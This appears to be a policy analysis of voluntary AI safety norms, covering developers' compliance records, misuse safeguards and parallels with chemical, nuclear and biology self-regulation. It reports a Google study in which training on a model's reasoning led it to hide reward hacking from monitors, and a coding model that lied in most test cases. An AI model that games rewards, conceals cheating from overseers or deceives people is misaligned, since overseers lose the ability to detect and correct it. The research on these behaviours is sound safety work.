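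A safeguard can prevent only the harm that a model would otherwise make possible. If the models of summer 2025 gave novices no real help with these tasks, making the models refuse would have done little to stop novices, whatever its effect on more skilled attackers. The models of late 2026 are far more capable. The forecasters had also estimated the annual risk for different results of a future trial in which 5% of novices succeed without AI. They put it at 0.3% if 5% also succeed with AI, 0.7% if 25% do, and 1.3% if half do. A perfect safeguard could therefore remove up to 0.4 percentage points of annual risk in the second case and 1 point in the third.

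The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. At first, a quarter of them put the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

### Removing hacking data from an open model

The biological forecast assumed that frontier developers would keep their weights private, but some leading Chinese developers publish theirs. They can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and they can't filter requests from people who run it on their own computers, so any lasting protection has to be in the model itself.

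The Chinese company Moonshot tried one such protection on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. Maier (2026) describes the method in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed the model getting better at hacking as training continued, although nobody had trained it to attack. The company removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choosing.

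The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker using the released model would still succeed at most of these tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Without the cuts, the upgrade would have added about 57 percentage points, so removing the data reduced the gain by only about a sixth.

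Moonshot's figures also provide a rare numerical example of a weakest link. Its model solved 90.5% of the tasks without the cuts and 81% with them, while a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%. Because Moonshot released the version with the cuts, an attacker free to choose between the two companies' models would use DeepSeek's and lose only 4.8 points, about half of the 9.5 that Moonshot gave up. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts and lost as much, its model would have scored about 76%. The attacker's best option would then have been Moonshot's model, and the loss would have been the full 9.5 points.

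A shared norm of removing such data would therefore do more than one company's policy, but by this measure it would not make open models safe. Moonshot aimed only to keep open models from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As closed models improve, this standard permits more dangerous open ones.

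Moonshot's comparison covers one model, one way of selecting data and one test. Removing biological data might have a larger or smaller effect, and a skilled attacker might restore some of the lost ability with further training. A test score also doesn't measure how many attacks the cuts will prevent. If most attackers need only easy exploits, a model that scores 81% may be as useful to them as one that scores 90.5%.

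It is also unclear how much useful ability the cuts removed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so the cuts didn't prevent it from competing. Measuring their effect on general coding would require the uncut version's score on the same test. The cuts also take some help away from defenders, who use hacking skills to find flaws before attackers do. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same with-and-without comparison. As a norm, this would take little extra work for a company that had already trained both versions, and it would show whether Moonshot's result is typical.

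### Penalising written reasoning

The norm against penalising written reasoning is based on the prediction that a penalised model will hide its cheating instead of stopping. To estimate the effect, Google analysed an existing small training run, separate from its production models, that directly trained the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results on reward hacking from Google's safety report. Reward hacking is when a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

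Anyone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought it was becoming more honest. If the 26% rise in those features reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number of hacks its reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

Google also examined a comparable run after the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This makes it much more likely that training on the reasoning caused the silence, rather than continued training alone.

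This result supports the norm. A monitor that flagged every mention of a hack would have missed about one hack in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. A developer that avoids the penalty keeps this advantage whatever its rivals do, so the norm is worth following even if few others do. A developer might also break the norm by accident, for example by failing to notice that its grading system had access to the reasoning. A sincere promise may therefore not be enough unless someone, such as an embedded evaluator, checks the training records.

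One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, or whether a model would hide sabotage as readily as it hides shortcuts. The 11.2% figure also shows that some hacks were silent from the start. And models may be able to keep things out of their reasoning even without any penalty. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what it writes there. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it did not yet exist. The norm may preserve a useful warning sign, but can't guarantee one.

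### Reports, audits and real incidents

Incident reports and outside audits were among the highest-rated measures in the expert survey, but the ratings don't show how many incidents either would prevent. Uuk and colleagues themselves call for empirical evidence on whether the measures work.

Comparing the number of reported incidents before and after developers adopt a reporting norm would be misleading. Suppose developers have 100 incidents a year and report 20% of them. After they adopt the norm, incidents fall to 60, but they report 80%. The public count rises from 20 to 48 although there are 40% fewer incidents. Researchers would need a way to find incidents that doesn't depend on developers' willingness to report them, such as having outsiders regularly inspect their internal records.

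The effect of audits is hard to measure because the companies that invite auditors may already be the most careful. A low number of accidents at those companies would not prove that the audits had prevented any. A better measure would be how many serious faults auditors find after a company has finished its own tests, and what share of those the company fixes before release. Even this would miss faults that the company avoided because it knew auditors were coming.

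The worst outcomes are too rare for norms to be compared by waiting to see how often they happen. At an annual risk of 1.25%, an epidemic of the kind in the biological study would happen about once in 80 years, and at 0.4% about once in 250 years. A decade without an epidemic would not show which of the two risks the world was facing. Ranking norms by how well they prevent such disasters therefore requires measuring something more frequent and estimating how it relates to the disaster.

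The forecasters in the study by Parry and colleagues translated hypothetical success rates in a laboratory into the annual risk of an outbreak. No similar estimate yet links a hacking score of 81% to the damage from cyberattacks, or a given rate of silent cheating to the chance that people lose control of an AI system. Even rough estimates of this kind would let readers compare Moonshot's and Google's norms with the biological safeguards in the same units.

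## Who has adopted existing commitments, and who has kept them?

The best evidence of how likely developers are to follow a norm is how they treated earlier ones. How many developers signed a code, how much it requires, and how fully the signatories complied are separate measures that people often conflate, and they can give very different impressions of the same code. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Five of the seven had published the safety framework that the commitments call for. Four of those five had once promised to halt development under certain conditions, and all four have since weakened or dropped the promise.

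### Counting signatures

In December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published frontier safety policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve were among the 20 Seoul signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two, IBM and Samsung, did less than they had promised. IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

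These counts are a poor guide to coverage because they give Naver the same weight as OpenAI and leave out companies that never signed. The next table shows where the nine companies in the index stood in June 2026. Its last column refers to a voluntary questionnaire on safety practices that the G7 countries launched in 2025, and the answers are public.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | EU code of practice | G7 questionnaire |
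|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Published | Signed | Answered |
| OpenAI | Signed | Published | Signed | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Published | Signed | Answered |
| Meta | Signed | Published | Refused | No |
| xAI | Signed | Published | Signed one chapter | No |
| Mistral | Signed | None | Signed | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Signed | None | No public position | No |
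| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | None | No public position | No |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | None | No public position | No |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon and Microsoft. Most of the others are small or don't build frontier models. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but that chapter is written for the most advanced models, so for the risks discussed here, its partial signature commits it to nearly as much as a full one would.

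Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in a statement reported by Euronews (2025) that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Euronews noted that Meta must still obey the Act itself. However, the European Commission lists Meta among the companies that signed a separate code in 2026 on marking AI-generated content.

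### Chinese developers and open weights

Chinese adoption looks very low if judged by the Seoul list. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Zhipu was at first the only Chinese frontier company to sign. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three had published a framework.

Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic code, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Seventeen did so in December 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Signatories including Alibaba and Baidu promised to tell the public what their models can and cannot do, and to study frontier risks such as agents that people cannot control. In July 2025, DeepSeek and other signatories described how they had carried out the commitments, though these were the companies'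 own accounts. AI Frontiers also reports that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and the safety organisation Concordia AI have published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks.

Chinese developers also work under binding national rules, so a company without a voluntary document may still take precautions. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules for this reason. The reviewers still gave Z.ai and Alibaba low grades, and one reviewer described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

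Low adoption among developers that release open weights is a particular problem for norms against misuse, because the protection these norms provide depends on the developer with the weakest safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind them in safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba have released open-weight models without presenting safety evaluations comparable to those for a similar model released weeks earlier.

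However, a company can take precautions without signing anything. Moonshot, which removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, is on neither the Seoul list nor the EU list. Mistral, which also releases open weights, is on both lists but has not published a framework and received the lowest overall score in the index.

### How far companies kept the White House commitments

The most thorough study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, in which Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. Seven companies signed originally, eight joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

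Using the original wording, the researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest until it agreed.

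The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
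| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack the models to find dangers | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two different averages for the commitment to protect model weights, and the difference comes entirely from Palantir's score. The paper names Palantir among eleven companies that scored 0%, but its detailed results give Palantir 100%. With either score, this commitment had the lowest average.

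The score for marking audio and images is inflated because many of the fourteen companies with full scores got them by making no models that generate either. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Scores based on public evidence measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that does 24 of the 30 things but publishes evidence for only 16 would score 53%, the same as the average company in the study, although its real compliance is 80%. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company could keep a promise in private and still score zero on it. Companies also have good reason not to publish exactly how they protect their model weights, because the details could help thieves. But for each question about security, at least one company satisfied it, which suggests to the researchers that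 the others could disclose more.

The method can also give companies too much credit, because the researchers counted constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Even a perfect measure of compliance wouldn't show what the commitments changed. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some of that group's compliance would have happened without the commitments. That part should not count towards a norm's value in the expected-value formula, which compares the outcome with promoting no norm.

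### How much the safety frameworks require

A company can fully comply with its safety framework and still achieve little if the framework requires little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored the contents of the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

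They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Anthropic would gain 20 percentage points by doing this, and Cohere would gain 46.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
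| Identification: finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting and measuring acceptable risk | 17% | 39% |

Copying would help most with governance, where companies can borrow from industries that already have risk officers and auditors. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was also zero. Copying would help least with risk analysis, where every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

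Each promise has already been made by some company, which is evidence that each is feasible on its own. It is weaker evidence that one company could keep all of them, since a rule that is easy for a small developer to follow might be hard for a company training the largest models. A framework that adopted all of them would still meet only about half of the benchmark. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They scored whether each commitment was present in the document, so the scores are little evidence of how good a commitment is or whether the company keeps it.

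Some of the strongest commitments have since weakened. At Seoul, signatories agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in Anthropic's case through a revision in February 2026. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. Only months earlier, METR had found conditions for halting development in eight policies, four of them from these companies.

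It is debatable whether these changes broke the Seoul commitments, since the text allows signatories to change their approach if they explain why in public. Frequent changes also make compliance harder to judge, because an auditor who finds that a company followed its policy has to specify which version. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025, and five more since February 2026.

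### The latest scorecard

The July 2026 index uses a broader measure than either study. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. The other five scored below 1: Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33.

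Alibaba, which has signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code, scored more than twice as high as Mistral, which has signed both. This is a reason not to treat a signature as evidence of safety. But the overall score doesn't measure compliance either, because it also covers test results, military work and lobbying, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

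The ratings of how far companies have implemented their frameworks rely partly on what the companies report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated xAI's framework as substantially implemented. The 2026 edition, for which xAI did not return the survey, rated it as "in progress". The change may reflect xAI's conduct, the missing survey or both.

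A company's conduct towards whistleblowers can differ from its policy. The institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy 4.7 out of 10 for quality, not far below the highest score, Anthropic's 5.7. But reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising the company. An employee deciding whether to report a danger would probably pay more attention to that enforcement than to the policy.

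### Disputed breaches

The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. That month the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. A missed deadline is easy to establish, but later disputes have mostly been about what a rule means or which model it covers. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which Gallagher wrote for The Midas Project, describes three of these disputes.

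In August 2025, six months late, xAI published a full framework, which said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher answers that loss of human control is arguably a greater danger in models that act as agents, as coding models often do.

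OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classified it as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

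**Google and Gemini 3 Deep Think.** Google promises new evaluations when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that new model.

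The case against xAI is the strongest, because both the limit and the score were public numbers and the dispute is only about an exception. The case against OpenAI depends on how one reads its framework. The case against Google depends on which model was running and what the unpublished evaluations covered, and outsiders can check neither. Gallagher's group campaigns for companies to keep their promises, so its reading of an unclear rule is unlikely to favour them, but no neutral body exists to give a better one. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, the laboratories write the commitments, define the risks and choose the evaluation criteria, and they don't have to justify their decisions to anyone.

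A company can also avoid an obvious breach by deciding that a model has not reached a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But any if-then commitment would create the same pressure if the company that would have to stop also does the measuring.

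### Does cost or ease of checking explain the pattern?

The White House scores seem to support both explanations. Companies scored well on public reporting, which is cheap and visible, and badly on protecting weights, which is expensive and mostly hidden. But the study could credit companies only for what they disclosed, so it would have found low compliance with a hidden norm even if every company had followed it. Comparing equally visible promises avoids this problem.

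All 16 companies published information about what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations, even though anyone can check for either. Describing a model's abilities also helps to sell it, whereas a safety evaluation takes extra work and may reveal faults. Half of the companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who find flaws, although such rewards are fairly cheap and work only if people know about them. Besides the expense, a company that invites strangers to look for faults risks embarrassment.

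Companies have not always kept their promises, even when they were easy to check. Anyone can see whether a Seoul signatory has published a framework, but eight of the 20 had not. Companies also weakened their promises to pause, which were public but could have shortened a developer's lead by months. Meta made a similar choice in Europe, where it signed the code on marking content but refused the broader one, which it considered too demanding.

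How much a developer gives up by keeping a commitment therefore explains more of the record than how easily others can check it. Checking can still make a breach more damaging to the developer if customers, employees or a government respond to what it reveals. So far they have seldom had much more than disputed wording to respond to. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had put a durable alternative in place. The White House Accord of September 2026, which includes outside audits, is too recent to have a record.

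For the expected ranking, this evidence supports a fairly high probability that developers will publish some kind of risk report, and a lower probability that it will contain what outsiders most need to know. There is no direct record yet for waiting periods or caps on computing power. The nearest precedent is the promise to pause, which all four leading developers that made it have since weakened or dropped.

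## What do self-regulation and treaties in other fields show?

The oldest AI code dates from July 2023, which is too recent to show whether signing one makes companies safer over the long run. Chemical companies, nuclear utilities, biologists and governments have followed shared rules for decades. In some cases, researchers could measure what happened to those who joined and those who didn't.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

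In 1984 a chemical accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans blamed the whole chemical industry. The US industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. The code contained over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. The association could expel members, but it expelled none for poor performance in the programme's first decade.

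In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. US law requires factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners have joined such a code. King and Lenox collected these reports for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

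The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but two analyses found no sign that the code helped. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The second, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant difference between the two groups. It depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect.

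King and Lenox suggest two reasons. First, membership is most valuable to companies with poor performance to hide, because outsiders find it harder to tell good performers from bad ones when all of them display the same badge. Second, nobody makes companies do the work that membership requires once they have joined.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members in 1990, but this is weaker evidence for the first reason than it seems. The association imposed the code on all its existing members, so many had joined before the code existed. Companies that joined later were not noticeably dirtier than those that were already members.

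In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of the code from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. If local rules force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but nothing changes directly at its plant in Louisiana. They therefore used conditions at a company's other plants to predict membership. In their final analysis of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Neither this analysis nor an earlier draft found a reduction, but the draft found no average change in pollution per employee, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

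King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would fix the programme, and the association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents either. A plausible explanation is that the code prescribed management practices, not levels of pollution, so a certifier could confirm that a company had a programme for reducing waste even if the waste did not fall.

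The programme may have done better on accidents before certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimated that membership cut serious accidents at members' plants by 69%, from 4.3 to 1.3 per 100 plants per year. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and it depends heavily on the statistical correction, because members' plants had more accidents than other plants. The proposed explanation is that accidents cost companies money in liability and insurance, and closer attention from managers can prevent some of them cheaply. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and a company may gain nothing from cutting pollutants that the law doesn't limit. The same code may therefore have worked only where compliance was profitable.

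The chemical industry's Responsible Care program resembles AI developers' safety frameworks in that each company sets its own targets and mostly judges its own progress. AI developers also share a reputation, which a code can protect without making anyone safer. Barnett and King found that self-regulation in the chemical industry reduced the spillover of harm from participants to the wider industry.

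Researchers could detect the code's failure because the law required every large plant to report its emissions. The main difference with AI is that no comparable public record covers safety failures inside AI companies, so a similar code could fail there without anyone noticing. On the other hand, the chemical association had about 180 members, while only a handful of companies are at the AI frontier, so it is easier to notice one that shirks.

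### Nuclear power: inspection by rivals' engineers

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. By the end of the year, US nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police their own plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at the worst plant could put every other plant out of business.

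The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which considered copying INPO for offshore drilling, describes how it worked around 2010. A team of about 20 people inspected each plant every two years. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were engineers from other utilities who joined for one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant and several more analysing what it found. INPO matched industry salaries, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected.

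INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant scored 4 had to explain the grade on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with the top grade. The public never saw the grades, which probably made it easier for plants to be frank with inspectors.

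The grades also affected costs, because the industry's mutual insurer could inspect them and charged well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove to the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and would have risked losing its insurance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, backed all this with its power to close a plant. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". From 1984, INPO repeatedly reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When its owner submitted a recovery plan, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. According to the oil spill commission, other utilities took INPO much more seriously after that.

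Safety did improve. According to slides published by CSIS (2011), a Washington think tank, automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year in the 1980s to about zero, and workers' radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its former level. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examined 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991. It found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell substantially, mostly after 1985, and that the fall was concentrated in plants that had been among the worst. One would expect this pattern if peers were pressing the worst performers to improve.

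However, it is also what one would expect from a stricter regulator. The NRC increased its own inspections and training requirements after the accident, and every US nuclear utility had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Plants that started worst also had the most room to improve. The evidence supports the combination of INPO and the NRC, but it can't show how much INPO would have achieved alone.

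Critics also dispute how well INPO enforced its standards. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer, pointed to a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and to shutdowns of more than a year at several others. INPO's standards are stricter than the law, so a plant that breaks the law must already have fallen below them. In each of these cases, therefore, INPO had failed to correct the problem in time. Lochbaum still accepted that plants were performing better than in the past.

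New companies are now testing whether the arrangement can survive a change in the industry. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. In July the developer TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO itself (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). The NRC's chair has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is strong. If Rees was right that INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC's power to step in, fewer inspections could weaken one of the reasons that culture is strong.

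Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few companies, a risk of catastrophe, and experts whom governments struggle to hire. A disaster at one AI developer might also lead governments to restrict all of them. But nuclear utilities ran a small number of well-known designs at fixed sites, and regulation limited competition between them. One utility could lend engineers to inspect another without giving away the basis of its business.

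AI developers compete directly and guard their methods, which makes them more like oil companies than nuclear plant operators. Oil companies' technology changes often, and the oil spill commission thought their secrecy might be an obstacle to creating an INPO for drilling. Using independent evaluators would avoid much of this problem, but would lose some of the expertise and peer pressure that come from using a rival's engineers. AI developers could more easily copy the private meeting at which chief executives hear each other's grades.

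### Recombinant DNA: a pause that held

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, DNA joined from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. No accident had happened, and nobody knew how great the danger was.

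Berg later recalled that everyone observed the pause, although nobody had the power to enforce it. No inspectors checked the laboratories, so the evidence for his claim is that no breach is known. But scientists who broke the pause would have gained little unless they published, and publishing would have exposed them.

Several other conditions made restraint easier. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of their leaders knew each other. Governments funded most of the work, so scientists who ignored the request risked their grants as well as their reputations. The biotechnology industry hardly existed. Researchers also had plenty of other work to do during the pause, and they knew that a conference would follow to decide how the experiments could resume.

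About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead if precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as research continued without the feared harm.

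Competition soon tested the rules. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier before the National Institutes of Health had certified it. Looking back in 2008, Berg thought scientists in public institutions should agree on regulation early, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

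By that standard, AI is late. As at Asilomar, people at the frontier have warned about their own work. But the biologists gave up a narrow class of experiments for about seven months, whereas a general pause in frontier training would stop the main activity of companies with billions of dollars at stake. A closer equivalent in AI would be a short pause on one kind of experiment, such as letting models train their successors without supervision, with a set date for deciding what precautions would allow those experiments to resume.

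### Treaties: broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

The problem with voluntary codes is more severe for treaties, because no higher authority can force a country to join or stay. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that such treaties will attract many countries only when cooperation achieves little more than each country would achieve alone.

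An example with invented numbers shows why. Each of ten countries can take a measure that loses it 5 points but gives every country, including itself, 2 points. No country would do this alone. If all ten do it, each gains 20 points and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. But a country that leaves while the other nine continue gains 18 and loses nothing, so it does better by leaving.

Countries keep leaving until three remain. Each of the three receives 6 points and gives up 5. They all stay because if one left, the other two would each receive only 4 points while still giving up 5. Those two would then stop contributing as well, and the country that left would end up with nothing.

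If each country's participation earns every country only 0.55 points, the measure is worthwhile only when all ten take part, since each then receives 5.5 points and gives up 5. No country leaves, because any departure would end the agreement.

| | Measure worth 2 points to each country | Measure worth 0.55 points to each country |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that stay in | 3 | 10 |
| Total gain with those countries | 45 | 5 |
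| Total gain if all ten took part | 150 | 5 |

The treaty that every country joins achieves a ninth as much as the one most countries refuse to join, so ranking them by number of signatories would put the less effective treaty first.

Negotiators can also weaken a valuable measure to keep every country in the treaty. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), Barrett showed that this can work better than a demanding treaty with few members when countries deal with each other repeatedly. In the example, a weaker version of the first measure, with costs and benefits reduced in proportion, would achieve more than the three-country treaty if all ten countries took part and each did more than 30% of what the full measure required.

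The example assumes a proportional norm, where each participant's contribution adds to the total. For a weakest-link norm, such as safeguards against misuse, a modest rule followed by all ten developers would usually do more good than a strict one followed by only three.

Barrett's favourite exception is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. It is both broad and deep. Every member of the United Nations joined, and the countries went from promising to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals to phasing them out. The treaty banned members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing access to most of the market, so joining became the better choice.

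A norm for AI developers could work the same way if governments, insurers or large customers dealt only with companies that complied. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, and some expected to profit from them. A developer that accepts a limit on capabilities has no obvious substitute to sell to customers who want the most capable model.

### When high compliance means little

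In *On Compliance* (1993), the international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty promises, usually without any threat of punishment. When states break a promise, the cause is often unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change. They therefore expected clearer rules and practical help to work better than penalties.

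George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than what they would have done anyway. Compliance is then high and enforcement seems unnecessary, but only because governments have little reason to cheat. The more a treaty requires, the more a government can gain by cheating, and the greater the punishment needed to prevent it. High compliance with undemanding treaties therefore doesn't show that states would comply with demanding ones without enforcement.

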